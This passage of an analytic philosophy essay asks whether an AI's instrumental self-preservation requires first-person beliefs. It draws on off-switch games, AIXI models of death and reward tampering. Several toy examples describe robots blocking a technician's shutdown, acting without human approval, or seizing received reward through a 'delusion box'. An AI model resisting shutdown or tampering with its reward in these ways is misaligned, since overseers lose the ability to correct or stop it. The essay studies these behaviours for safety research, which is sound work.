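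5. On average, then, waiting is worth at least as much as either alternative.
6. If U might be negative, waiting is strictly better than acting. If U might be positive, it is strictly better than switching off.

No step of the argument depends on "me" or "I". The phrases "switch me off" and "I'll get to do it" matter only for whether the action happens. The payoffs and the proof would stay the same if H's approval passed the job to a second robot that would do it as well as R.

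Step 2 relies on a fact about R, namely that H's switch stops the machine that would otherwise carry out the action. If the switch were wired to a different robot, the action would go ahead whatever H did, and waiting would be worth 2, the same as acting. But a technician could learn this fact from a wiring diagram, without being R or thinking about R in the first person.

An auditor with the same information as R could follow all six steps and conclude that waiting is R's best move. The auditor would not then wait, because the move is R's to make. The proof ends with a ranking of R's moves. It does not cover how R gets from that ranking to making a move, which is the step where Perry would look for a first-person belief.

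### What the later versions add

Wängberg and colleagues recast the game so that a chance player, Nature, first draws the facts that R does not know, which are the value of the action and whether H is rational or "anti-rational", meaning that she always picks the worse option. Five numbers then determine R's best move: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that H is rational in each case. In the running example, if H is rational with probability r in both cases, waiting is worth 6r − 4(1 − r), or 10r − 4, and R should wait if r is above 0.6. When r is 0.5, waiting is worth 1, as it was with the fair coin.

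The action can be good or bad and the human H can be rational or anti-rational, which gives four subgames that, in Wängberg and colleagues' words, the robot R "can find himself in". R has the same three moves in every subgame, and it would know which subgame it was in if it learned whether the action was good and whether H was rational. Its ignorance is therefore about the action and H, unlike that of Lewis's two gods, neither of whom knew which god he was.

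In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, H sends R a message containing a set of preferences, for example between risottos with different amounts of butter. R uses the message to estimate H's taste, and can then make a new recipe, keep to the old one or let H decide. R is uncertain about H's taste and the random errors in her choices. If H makes such errors, R defers only if it remains uncertain about her taste. In 1,000 simulations with 30 preferences each, a robot that relied on a single best estimate never deferred.

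The off switch plays little part in this mathematics. Whether R does nothing or H switches R off, the payoff is the value of the old recipe. Benavoli and colleagues simply interpret a robot that doesn't defer as one that disables the switch.

Their follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), does give shutdown its own symbol. Each option now consists of a task outcome and a variable that is 1 if R shuts down and 0 if it stays on. R can block a shutdown by setting the variable to 0, or cause one by setting it to 1. H also commands R to shut down or stay on, and R obeys if H's utility includes a large enough bonus for obedience. If the task outcomes differ in value by at most 5, a bonus of 6 is enough, because R would lose 6 by blocking an ordered shutdown and could gain at most 5.

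The shutdown variable in the equations is only an input to H's utility, although Benavoli and colleagues write that a robot that blocks "prevents its own shutdown". If the variable instead recorded whether the office heating was off, R would obey commands about the heating for the same reason.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, rewards deference directly. Waiting scores +1, while acting and switching off each score −1, and this score is weighted heavily enough to override the value of the task. Nayebi also defines "agent-off" states as those that result when R switches itself off, or when R waits and H presses the switch. By this definition, if H's switch only turned off a lamp, the resulting states would still count as agent-off. The formalism identifies R's shutdown by the moves that lead to it, and R does not have to recognise the machine that goes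 off as itself.

R can also have information that H lacks. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues describe a human who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and R does not know which. R has code that works on only one version, again with equal probability, and H does not know which. The table shows what running the code is worth:

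| H's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If R always waits, H does best by pressing the switch on version 1.0 and allowing the code on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better if R runs the 1.0 code without asking and waits only when it has the 2.0 code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. R therefore bypasses H half the time, even though H is fully rational and they want the same thing. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving H more information, or R less, can make R defer less often. But in this example, R has private information only about the code and has no beliefs about itself.

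R comes closest to having a model of itself in a related game without an off switch. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and only the human knows the target shape. The robot, called R3, models a simpler robot, R1, which interprets each human move as if the human were working alone. R3 then works out what a human would do to get the right help from R1, and uses this to interpret the real human's moves.

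In one position, if R1 starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, the human can't stop it from building that shape. R3 can avoid this because it treats the human's choice between two equally good moves as a hint.

R3's calculations therefore include R1, a model of a robot in R3's own position. R3 uses R1 only to predict the human and does not follow R1's policy. R1 stands for a robot the human might expect to be working with, and R3 can use the model without representing itself as the human's partner. R1 is at most an impersonal representation of R3, and arguably not a representation of R3 at all.

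### Beliefs about the robot's own reliability

Neth argues that deference is not guaranteed even if the robot is uncertain about human preferences, partly because the human's signals may be misleading. Suppose Rob now thinks that the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking her is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer has a probability ε of not matching what she wants, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2 per cent. In the running example the threshold was 40 per cent, because R was much less confident that the action was good.

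Deferring also differs from learning what Alice thinks, because Rob gives up the option of ignoring her answer. If ε is 2 per cent, hearing the answer while staying free to ignore it is worth 40, since Rob would book whatever she said, and deferring is worth slightly less. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's related point that a robot with wrong initial beliefs about the human's values or rationality can resist correction even within the framework designed to prevent this.

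Neth's other objection does involve beliefs about the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared theorem 1 to I. J. Good's 1967 proof that, under certain assumptions, free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. As Neth points out, one assumption is that the agent is certain it will revise its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule. Brian Skyrms had noted that the agent must also be certain it will choose the best act afterwards. An advanced AI might reasonably doubt both. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable, and the mechanism that updates a physical system's beliefs can malfunction.

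The original game does not need this assumption, because once R waits, H's decision takes effect automatically and R has no further choice. Neth recognises that the objection about learning applies to a version in which Rob hears Alice's answer and then decides for himself.

Suppose that, in the running example, R hears H's verdict before deciding, but has a probability q of doing the opposite of what the verdict supports. Waiting is worth 6 − 10q, so R should act at once if q is above 0.4. The same formula applies if R is certain to follow the verdict but H has a probability q of giving the wrong one, so R's doubts about itself affect the calculation in the same way as its doubts about H.

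R now needs a belief about a system that is in fact R, but the belief need not be first-personal. R could estimate q from test records for whichever system will make the second decision. It would get the same value for waiting even if it did not identify that system as itself.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that explicitly assumes the agent predicts what it would choose at the next step after each available action, and uses these predictions to evaluate the actions. Under this and five other assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get if its shutdown button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the button. The predictions must be about the system that will make the next choice, but Thornley's assumption does not specify how the agent identifies that system.

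## What death means in these models

In the models described so far, an agent that is off still has a payoff, and in an MDP it also keeps choosing actions. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied agents whose interaction with the world can stop. They proved that such an agent can avoid death without any symbol for it, and that subtracting a constant from every reward can make the same agent seek death.

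### No further percept, or the same one for ever

In each cycle, their agent takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. The agent's policy determines the next action from the history of actions and percepts.

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, a theoretical ideal that Hutter introduced in 2000 and no computer can run. Its environment is unknown, so it assigns weights to a vast class of possible environments that computer programs can describe, with more weight on those with shorter descriptions. It updates the weights as percepts arrive, then takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

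Some of these programs stop producing percepts at some point, and no algorithm can pick out all the ones that do. AIXI therefore has to use *semimeasures*, which are like probability distributions except that their probabilities may add up to less than 1. For example, after a certain action, a semimeasure might give one percept a probability of 0.5, another 0.3, and every other percept 0, leaving 0.2 unassigned.

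Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.2 as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that the environment doesn't produce its next percept. The policy can only respond to a history that ends in a percept, so the agent takes no further actions.

Another definition of death is closer to the terminal states of earlier sections. The agent dies when it enters a state it can never leave, where it receives the same percept at every later step, whatever it does. The observation in this percept makes no difference, but the modeller has to choose the reward.

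By Theorem 5, the two definitions give every policy the same value if the reward in the death state is 0. The proof adds a death percept that has a reward of 0 and repeats forever, and gives it the missing probability of 0.2 so that the probabilities add up to 1. Expected reward is the sum of each reward multiplied by its probability, so the new terms are all 0 and the total stays the same.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give a small example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. At each step, an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1 or a risky action with a reward of 2. Half the time, the risky action ends the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at the first step counts for ½ of its full value, at the second step for ¼, and so on. Always playing safe is worth ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔, so playing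 safe is better. If the risky reward were 4, always taking the risk would be worth 4/3, so it would be better. The agent treats death as a loss of future rewards, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

### How negative rewards reverse the behaviour

A reward of 0 is the worst possible if all other rewards are positive, and the best possible if they are all negative. Martin and colleagues show that AIμ, an agent that already knows its true environment, will not take an action that leads to certain, immediate death if rewards are never negative and some available action has a value other than 0 (theorem 7). If all rewards are negative and at least one such fatal action is available, AIμ will take one (theorem 8).

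Suppose an agent can stay on and receive 0.5 at every step, or switch off. At a discount rate of 0.9, staying on is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Now subtract 1 from every reward:

| Rewards | Staying on | Off, with no more percepts | Off, as a state whose reward shifts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| all lowered by 1 | −5 | 0 | −10 |

If switching off ends the percepts, subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the value of switching off at 0, because there is no reward to reduce, and the agent now prefers it. If Off is an ordinary state, its reward falls from 0 to −1 along with the others, and staying on is still better by 5. Leike and Hutter (2015) accordingly note in *On the Computability of AIXI* that shifting the rewards leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the environment is a proper probability measure.

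The convention also affects how often shutdown is optimal across different reward functions. In the fork with resting places A, B and C, Shutdown had the highest reward in a quarter of the cases, because it was as likely as A, B or C to receive any given reward. If we instead fix Shutdown's reward at 0 and draw the other three independently and uniformly from −1 to 1, Shutdown is best only when all three are negative, which has a probability of ½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛. Discounting does not change this if Start and Hub also have rewards of 0, because only the signs of the three rewards matter.

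If we draw the three rewards from 0 to 1 instead, Shutdown is never best, and if we draw them from −1 to 0, it always is. The swapping argument behind the power-seeking theorems doesn't apply to any of these cases, because it relies on giving Shutdown the other states' rewards.

The formula for adding up rewards can matter as much as their sign. Leike and Hutter point out that the original infinite-horizon definition of AIXI counted only the rewards in histories that never end. They describe an environment in which one action earns 1 and then ends everything, while the other earns a tiny reward, say 0.01, followed by an endless future with no rewards. The first action has the higher expected reward, but an agent using the original formula takes the second. The agent's apparent attachment to life, which loses it almost all the available reward, arises only because the formula ignores any reward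 followed by death. Martin and colleagues use a formula that counts every reward the agent receives.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. An agent that did best by dying would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself to the point of superintelligence. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, similarly propose building AIs whose only final goal is being shut down, partly so that this goal can act as a tripwire. Goldstein and Robinson also respond to the objection that such an AI would manipulate humans into shutting it down. Their AIs would have shutdown as an explicit goal, whereas AIμ seeks death in theorem 8 only because death is worth 0, which is greater than any negative reward.

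### Growing confidence in survival

Unlike AIμ, AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and Theorems 10 and 11 show that it tends to underestimate the danger. Every risky environment has a safe counterpart, constructed by scaling up the probabilities of the percepts at each step until they add up to 1. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it shifts belief from the risky environment to the safe one. Its estimate of the probability of dying at the next step approaches 0, however high the true probability is. Theorem 9 gives the same limit for a safe environment.

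Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that a road is always safe to cross and that each crossing has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the robot. The probability of surviving ten crossings is 1 under the safe hypothesis and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, under the dangerous one. If the robot survives ten crossings, its probability for the dangerous hypothesis therefore falls from 50 per cent to about 26 per cent. After surviving fifty, it is about 0.5 per cent.

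If the road is dangerous and a thousand such robots start crossing it, about 349 will survive ten crossings. Each survivor will have become more confident that the road is safe, while a person counting the wrecks will have no doubt that it is dangerous. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect. Only AIXI's own death could raise its belief in the risky environment relative to the safe counterpart, and AIXI can't learn anything from dying.

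The calculation uses only the percepts that have arrived, so it doesn't depend on a thought such as "I am still here". A clerk who read only R7's log would make the same adjustment after each entry. If the log stopped, the clerk would also see that and conclude that the road was dangerous. Their estimates would then differ because R7 never gets that evidence. R7 would change its estimate too if somebody told it about the wrecks.

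AIXI can go on believing that an action might kill it. In another of Martin and colleagues' examples, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so the risky environment and its safe counterpart predict exactly the same percepts. Since AIXI has never survived a jump, it has no reason to shift belief between them.

### Whether the agent represents death

Martin and colleagues conclude from theorem 5 that an agent can reason effectively about death without explicitly representing it. AIμ supports this conclusion because it has no death percept and no stated reward for dying, yet it chooses exactly as it would if it had both.

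AIμ still needs accurate information about which actions are fatal. In the cliff example, its model must assign a total probability of 0 to the percepts that could follow a jump and 1 to those that could follow the safe action. Without this difference, AIμ would have no reason to avoid the cliff. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes a similar case, in which someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. The missing probability carries the same information as a symbol for death would, so one could reasonably call it an implicit representation. But it cannot express how bad death is. A designer who wanted death to count as −3 per step would have to add an explicit death state.

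AIXI reasons less effectively about death, since it can become almost certain of surviving in an environment that is likely to kill it. Adding an explicit death percept wouldn't correct this, because the percept never appears in a living agent's history and adding it leaves the probabilities of all other percepts unchanged.

The missing probability may represent ignorance about what comes next rather than death. It arises when some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter describe the death interpretation as mainstream, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses it to explain why some rewards drop out of an agent's value. But Wyeth and Hutter consider the ignorance interpretation equally natural, and they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of dying.

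An agent then needs a rule for acting under ignorance, such as assuming the worst. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst possible future is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. An agent that is pessimistic about what it can't predict will therefore behave exactly like one that expects to die.

With other rewards, the two interpretations can give different results. If rewards range from −1 to 0, a pessimist values an unpredictable future at −10, so it prefers a steady −0.5, worth −5, and the reversal disappears. In the example with safe and risky actions, the smallest possible reward is 1. A pessimist therefore expects at least 1 at every step, worth 1 in total. Taking the risk adds another 1 at each step the predictions cover, worth ⅓. The total is 4/3, so the risky policy is now worth more than the safe one. In this case, the agent's caution depends on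 how the modeller interprets a number that the agent's hypotheses leave out.

Neither definition of death mentions the machine that dies. Under the first definition, no death would occur if a technician destroyed a robot and started a replica with the same history, which received the next percept on schedule. But a robot in perfect working order would count as dead if a faulty cable cut off all its percepts. Under the other definition, a working robot would count as dead if it faced a blank wall forever and nothing it did changed what it received.

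In these models, death is the end of a sequence of percepts. The model contains only one such sequence, so the agent never has to work out which percepts are its own. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau criticise the usual setting as unrealistic because it places the agent outside its environment. Because of this placement, AIXI has no model of its own hardware.

### Rewards in the world and rewards received

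The power-seeking theorems attach a reward to each state, and that reward counts whether or not the agent receives it. AIXI, by contrast, receives its reward as part of a percept. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) similarly distinguishes the reward that designers intend for a state from the observed reward, which the agent receives as input.

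In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent is meant to push diamonds into a goal area and keep rocks out. It can change the reward it receives for each by stepping on certain tiles. An agent that maximises observed reward uses the tiles so that it is rewarded for both, then collects rocks as well as diamonds. They analyse a remedy that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, in which the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function. The agent would then gain nothing from a change merely because it made later rewards larger.

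The distinction also matters for shutdown. A robot rewarded for coffee on the desk had no reason to block the technician if another robot would take over the deliveries. But suppose R7's reward is a signal that it receives after each delivery. R7 receives nothing once it is off, so waiting is worth 4.5 and blocking is worth 9. R7 therefore blocks the technician even if R8 would take over the deliveries.

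This looks more like a de se desire. The goal "that there be coffee on the desk" is selfless in Nolan's sense, while "that I receive the signal" attributes a property to oneself, as Lewis thought all desires do. If we copy R7's coffee goal into R8, both robots rank outcomes the same way. If both run AIXI's formula instead, they pursue different outcomes, just as two people who both think "I want the last biscuit" want different things. R7 maximises the signals that reach R7, and R8 maximises those that reach R8.

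A modeller could try to remove the difference by including the robots' inputs in the state, which Everitt and colleagues allow to cover the entire universe. The reward would then go to states in which R7's input register reads 1. But a copy of that goal in R8 would make R8 work to set R7's register to 1. The new wording is impersonal and names R7, so it does not capture what R7 and R8 had in common when both ran AIXI's formula.

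A goal defined by received reward therefore depends on which system has it, as a de se desire would. But R7 can have this goal without representing itself, because the formula adds up whatever arrives on the reward line, and the wiring determines which system the line belongs to.

Ring and Orseau show how far the pursuit of received reward can lead an agent towards self-preservation. They give an agent a "delusion box", which lets it change its inputs before they arrive. A reward-seeking agent will set the box to deliver the maximum reward at every step. It can then lose reward only if something alters the agent itself, and Ring and Orseau also let the environment rewrite the agent's code.

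They consider a special case in which the only possible replacement is a simple program that always does the same thing and makes the box output 0. They argue that the best reward-seeking agent then acts exactly like a "survival agent", whose utility is 1 as long as its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. The argument is informal and covers a simplified case, but they expect similar behaviour under reasonable real-world conditions.

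The survival agent's utility function compares the code that will choose the agent's next action with a fixed text, the original program. The model specifies which code that is. A second copy of the program stored elsewhere would not count, so the function does not simply express an impersonal desire for that text to exist.

Training may not determine which of these goals an agent has. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent given a large reward for some state of the world may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people. They argue that no observation can refute this conclusion. A robot trained to bring coffee could come to pursue either the coffee or the reward signal. If a technician reached for its switch while R8 stood ready to take over, the robot's behavior would depend on which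 goal it had.

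## The argument that self-preservation needs no first-person attitudes

In the models described so far, agents avoid shutdown when staying on serves their goals, and no symbol stands for an agent's thought of itself. This suggests an argument with three premises:

1. Under the right conditions, the best policy in these models avoids shutdown.
2. Nothing in the models represents the agent as itself.
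3. Avoiding shutdown in this way is instrumental self-preservation.

The conclusion is that instrumental self-preservation needs no de se attitudes.

The argument concludes only that self-preservation doesn't require first-person attitudes, so one possible case of self-preservation without them is enough to establish it. This is consistent with the possibility that people and many machines protect themselves by thinking "I am in danger". The argument also needs shutdown avoidance in only one environment, so it doesn't matter that a coffee robot with other rewards would leave its off switch alone.

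Drawing conclusions about agents from the models is the harder step, because the lack of a symbol for the self in a model is weak evidence about what goes on inside an agent. The argument requires a reason to think that an agent could do what the model describes without any de se attitude. Several philosophers have offered such reasons, though most were writing about people.

### Why François ducks

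Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, give two explanations of why a man called François ducks under a table.

| | With "I" | Without "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Someone is about to shoot François | Someone is about to shoot François |
| Belief | I am François, so someone is about to shoot me | (none) |
| Desire | That nobody shoot me | That nobody shoot François |
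| Belief | If I duck, nobody will shoot me | If François ducks, nobody will shoot him |
| Action | I duck | François ducks |

Cappelen and Dever think that an explanation without "I" can be complete, and that a single complete example would refute their opponents' claim that such explanations must be incomplete.

Another of their examples is closer to the coffee robot's case. Herman believes that his daughter Nora is in danger and that she will be safe if the door is closed. He wants her to be safe, so he closes the door. None of these attitudes mentions Herman, even by name. The robot's reasons could take the same form: a technician is reaching for the switch, coffee will get to the desk only if something covers the switch, and the goal is coffee on the desk.

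An explanation without "I" must still account for why François is the one who ducks, since anyone in the room might believe that he is in danger and want him to be safe. Cappelen and Dever answer with the *Action Inventory Model*. In this model, people form third-person intentions, including the intention that François duck, and each person has an inventory of actions they can perform. When people notice that an intention matches an action in their inventory, they act on it. An intention with no match leads to no action. Only François has "François ducks" in his inventory, so he is the one who ducks, even if others share the intention.

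Cappelen and Dever later described this model as a proof of concept, claiming only that some agent's action could work this way, not that human action does. They also describe a robot, Robbie, whose programmers give it some basic movements and a map of the world with coordinates measured from the centre of the Earth. Robbie is on the map as one more object, labelled "R". To put a book on a table, the program finds the book nearest to R, runs movements that close the gap between R and the book, and moves the book. The programmers then add target maps, and Robbie acts to make the world match them.

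The label R is a self-representation because it stands for Robbie, but it is impersonal because nothing on the map marks R as the object that Robbie *is*. Robbie may not even need the label. If its arms are fixed in place, the program can track other objects and trigger a movement whenever one reaches a certain spot. The arm is at that spot, but Robbie does not have to represent that.

A robot like Robbie could avoid shutdown. Suppose its target map shows coffee on the desk, and its program predicts that no coffee will arrive if anybody presses the switch at certain coordinates. The program then moves an arm over those coordinates. It treats the switch, like the cup, as an object that affects whether the coffee arrives.

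Even if Robbie succeeds only because the switch is its own, it need not represent that fact. Inferring that it must is an example of what Cappelen and Dever call the overrepresentation fallacy. Similarly, to catch a fly ball, a baseball fielder has to run so that the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation increases at a constant rate, but fielders can do this without beliefs about tangents if their eyes and legs respond in the right way.

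Cappelen and Dever, in *Acting Without Me*, make a similar argument about companies. Apple cuts a price because it wants more profit and believes that a lower price will bring it. Apple has no body to steer and no particular place from which it sees the world, so it is hard to say what de se beliefs would do for it. One of their examples comes close to self-preservation. If every member of Apple died at once, lawyers the company had hired could still defend its patents. Robbie is better evidence because one can doubt that a company literally has beliefs, though Cappelen and Dever argue that the usual reasons for treating corporate action as second-rate beg the question.

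### Inventories and action sets

An MDP's action set, like an action inventory, lists what a particular agent can do but does not include who that agent is. Suppose R7 and R8 both receive a reward of 1 for every cup R7 delivers, and a technician is reaching for R7's switch. R7 can block the technician. R8 is at the other end of the building but can telephone a supervisor, who will stop the technician 80 per cent of the time; otherwise, the technician will switch R7 off.

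As before, blocking is worth 9 and waiting is worth 4.5, whichever robot waits. Telephoning is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. R7 therefore blocks and R8 telephones. The robots have the same goal and the same information about the technician, but they act differently because they can do different things.

The Action Inventory Model resembles an MDP except in its treatment of intentions. In the model, the agent first forms an intention, and the inventory then filters it. R8 could intend that R7 block the technician, but it would not act on this intention, because R7's actions are not in R8's inventory. An MDP agent forms no such idle intentions, because its policy chooses only from the action set. It also has no matches between intentions and available actions to notice.

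This partly supports the no-attitudes argument. Noticing that an intention matches one's own abilities seems like it could require a de se belief, and an MDP agent never has to do it. But that is only because the modeller has already given R7 the actions that R7 can perform.

Cappelen and Dever's general method for removing de se attitudes from a theory of action is to suppose that a helpful god does what those attitudes would otherwise do. When François believes that François is in danger and wants François to be safe, the god sends him under the table. A less helpful god would wait until François also believed "I am François". The modeller plays the helpful god's role for R7. Cappelen and Dever see nothing wrong with such help, since François still acts without a first-person belief, but a real robot needs some actual source for it.

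### Thoughts that leave out the thinker

Perry himself described thoughts that concern something without representing it. In *Thought Without Representation* (1986), he imagines Z-land, whose inhabitants never leave or think about anywhere else. Prosser (2015) explains in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?* that Z-landers have no use for the word "here". When they say or think "it is raining", this is true if it is raining in Z-land, although nothing in the thought stands for Z-land. Perry calls the unrepresented place an unarticulated constituent. Other philosophers have extended the idea to thinkers. On their view, my thought "the cup is near" is true if the cup is near me, even if nothing in the thought stands for me.

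The state Off in the coffee robot's table also has an unarticulated constituent. The table covers only one robot, so it doesn't have to specify which robot is off. If a modeller adds a second robot, R8, there are four combinations of on and off, and "Off" no longer picks out one of them. A robot that never had to deal with other robots could manage with "Off" and "Running", just as Z-landers manage with "raining".

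Such a robot would have no self-representation, but it might still have a first-person attitude. A Z-lander who thinks "raining" and picks up an umbrella uses that thought just as other people use "it is raining here". Similarly, one could say that the lone robot uses "Off" as others use "I am off".

In *Modeling De Se Belief*, Molyneux and Teller design a very simple machine to show what that job is. The machine keeps a file on every object it encounters, including its beliefs and objectives concerning that object. One file is headed "Designated Agent". If the machine comes to believe that two files are about the same thing, it links them, and each then counts as containing the other's information. The machine's practical reasoning ends in conclusions of the form "instruct agent A to perform action B". If A's file is linked to the Designated Agent file, the machine sends the instruction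 through an internal channel and carries it out. Otherwise, it broadcasts the instruction to everyone else.

Suppose R7 works this way and concludes that R7 should block the technician. If the "R7" file has the link, R7's arm moves. If not, R7 announces this conclusion over its loudspeaker but does not move.

Molyneux and Teller conclude that this aspect of self-conception need not involve anything mysterious or specially subjective. A belief counts as de se because of its connection to action, and it doesn't need a prior first-person quality to produce the action. The word "I" isn't necessary either. When Tarzan says "Tarzan hungry!", he expresses the same attitude as someone who says "I'm hungry".

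This supports the no-attitudes argument only in part, because Molyneux and Teller explain de se belief rather than do without it. On their account, R7 has a de se belief once the files are linked. But R7 needs the link only because it issues two kinds of instruction. An MDP agent performs every action its policy selects, as if it had only the internal channel, so it doesn't have to sort its instructions and can do without the special file.

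### "Now" without "I"

Morgan (2023) argues in *Islands of Perspectival Thought* that intentional action requires thoughts about "now" but not thoughts about "I". He starts from an example by the philosopher Ofra Magidor, in which she intends that Oxfam receive a donation and feels in her pocket for a banknote. Her intention is about Oxfam and not about herself. It can still explain why she is the one who donates, because people's intentions can lead only to their own actions.

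Morgan tests this with a case in which he takes remote control of an unconscious person's body and uses it to shoot the President. His intention did not lead to somebody else's action, because the other person did not do anything. Morgan is the killer, and the body is more like a car he is driving.

Whoever has an intention is the one who will act on it, but she can have it for hours before she acts, so when she has it doesn't determine when she will act. Suppose that at 12.03 a patient intends to do her exercises at 12.03. This doesn't explain why she starts then, unless she also realises that it is 12.03 *now*.

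Morgan adds that if intentions lasted only for the moment they were formed, the time of an intention would determine the time of the action. Choices in an MDP work this way, since at each step the policy receives the current state and returns an action, which the agent performs at that step. By Morgan's reasoning, an MDP agent may therefore need neither "I" nor "now". A robot that decided in the morning to cover its switch at 12.03 would need something more, such as a clock that triggered the movement.

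Morgan accepts that adults who intend that Oxfam receive a donation will usually also intend to bring this about themselves. But an attitude can be present without explaining the action. Similarly, if engineers found a detailed self-model inside a robot that covered its off switch, they would still have to show that the robot covered the switch because of the self-model.

### François and Anais

Suppose Anais shares François's impersonal attitudes. She believes that someone is about to shoot François and that he will be safe if he ducks, and she wants him to be safe. François ducks, but Anais runs for help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to present an objection that Ninan and Stephan Torre have developed. If they share every attitude in the explanation, those attitudes don't seem to explain why only François ducks. The natural suggestion is that François also believes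 that he himself is François.

In Ninan's example, a bear chases Al while Betty watches. Al believes what he would express as "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave", and he wants the bear to leave, so we expect him to roll up in a ball. Ninan argues that we expect this because of a general law that anyone with that belief and that desire will be motivated to roll up, other things being equal. If we restate the belief as "If Al rolls up in a ball, the bear will leave", Betty can have it too, and the law fails because she has no reason to roll up.

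Cappelen and Dever reply that "Al rolls up" is an action available only to Al. Ninan answers that "rolls up" is available to both agents, and that we ordinarily say two people can perform the same action. Cappelen and Dever respond that no theory can predict behaviour under every description. For example, two people with the same beliefs and desires may differ in whether they do something dangerous because only one is in a dangerous place. They think it is enough if agents who share beliefs, desires *and* available actions perform actions with the same content.

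We can apply Ninan's objection to the two robots by giving each the action "raise arm", which covers the switch on the robot's own chest. Raising its arm keeps R7 running, which is worth 9, so R7 raises its arm. If R8 raises its arm, it covers the wrong switch and R7 still has only an even chance of continuing to run, which is worth 4.5, so R8 telephones as before. Both action sets now include "raise arm", so the difference in the robots' choices comes from the transition probabilities, because "raise arm leads to Running" is correct in R7's table but would be a mistake in R8's.

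A defender of first-person attitudes can argue that the entry for "raise arm", if it is a belief, looks like a de se one. On the traditional view that Ninan describes, a proposition cannot be true for one person and false for another. But the entry is correct for R7 and incorrect for R8, just as "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave" is true for Al and false for Betty.

One could reword the entry as "if R7 raises its arm, R7 keeps running", which is correct for both robots. Something then has to connect this sentence to R7's motors and not to R8's. It might be what the philosopher Ruth Millikan calls an "active self-name", an internal name for someone whom the thinker knows how to move directly. "R7" would then be an active self-name in R7 and an ordinary name in R8. Millikan denies that such know-how has anything to do with indexicals, words like "I" and "now" whose reference depends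 on the context. So the two sides may agree about how the robot works and disagree about whether the connection to its motors is part of an attitude.

Torre's version of the objection removes the difference in abilities. David's trousers catch fire, so he stops, drops and rolls, while Susan runs for a fire extinguisher. Torre then supposes Susan's neurons have a wireless connection to David's motor cortex, though she does not know this. She can now make David roll, and has the same impersonal reasons to do so as he has, but she still goes for the extinguisher. Torre concludes that she would also need to believe, in the first person, that this action was one of hers.

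Cappelen and Dever reply that people sometimes do what they don't believe they can do. An exhausted runner may finish an ultramarathon even though she is convinced that she can't. Suppose that David doesn't believe he can stop, drop and roll either. He and Susan could share all their attitudes, including de se ones, and he might still roll while she didn't. If so, adding de se attitudes would not explain the difference.

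At most, this shows that both sides have something left to explain. Cappelen and Dever tentatively suggest that the answer is habit. Infants discover their abilities by flailing about, and rewards turn some of these movements into dispositions without the infants needing any belief about what they can do. A reinforcement learning agent acquires its behaviour in much the same way. If R8 had a hidden connection to R7's arm, an optimal policy would use it whenever that was the best option. A learning agent might never discover the connection, or it might stumble on it, deliver more coffee and use it again, without ever representing the arm as its own.

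José Luis Bermúdez objects that someone could have all the impersonal attitudes and still fail to act, because she believes she is *not* the person they are about. R7 was in a similar position when it did not recognise itself on the corridor camera. Cappelen and Dever reply that, for almost any action, some belief would prevent it. Alex wants water and believes there is some in the glass, but she won't pick the glass up if she believes that doing so will cause everyone on Earth to be tortured. It doesn't follow that she must believe the opposite every time she has a drink. Likewise, a mistake about identity can stop R7 from protecting itself, but this doesn't prove that R7 needs a correct belief about its identity.

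### Prosser's regress

Prosser agrees with Cappelen and Dever that indexicals are not essential in themselves and that action requires no special kind of content. But he argues that ordinary action requires a special way of representing how one is related to other things.

Prosser's example is a creature that lives on a line and catches food by extending its tongue whenever a piece is exactly one metre away. Anyone else would normally need to know the positions of both the creature and the food to tell when the tongue should extend, but the creature needs only one piece of information. If it uses echoes, it can react whenever a sound takes about 6 milliseconds to return. Its state carries information about its distance from the food, but the creature doesn't have to represent itself. He calls such a representation *first-person redundant*.

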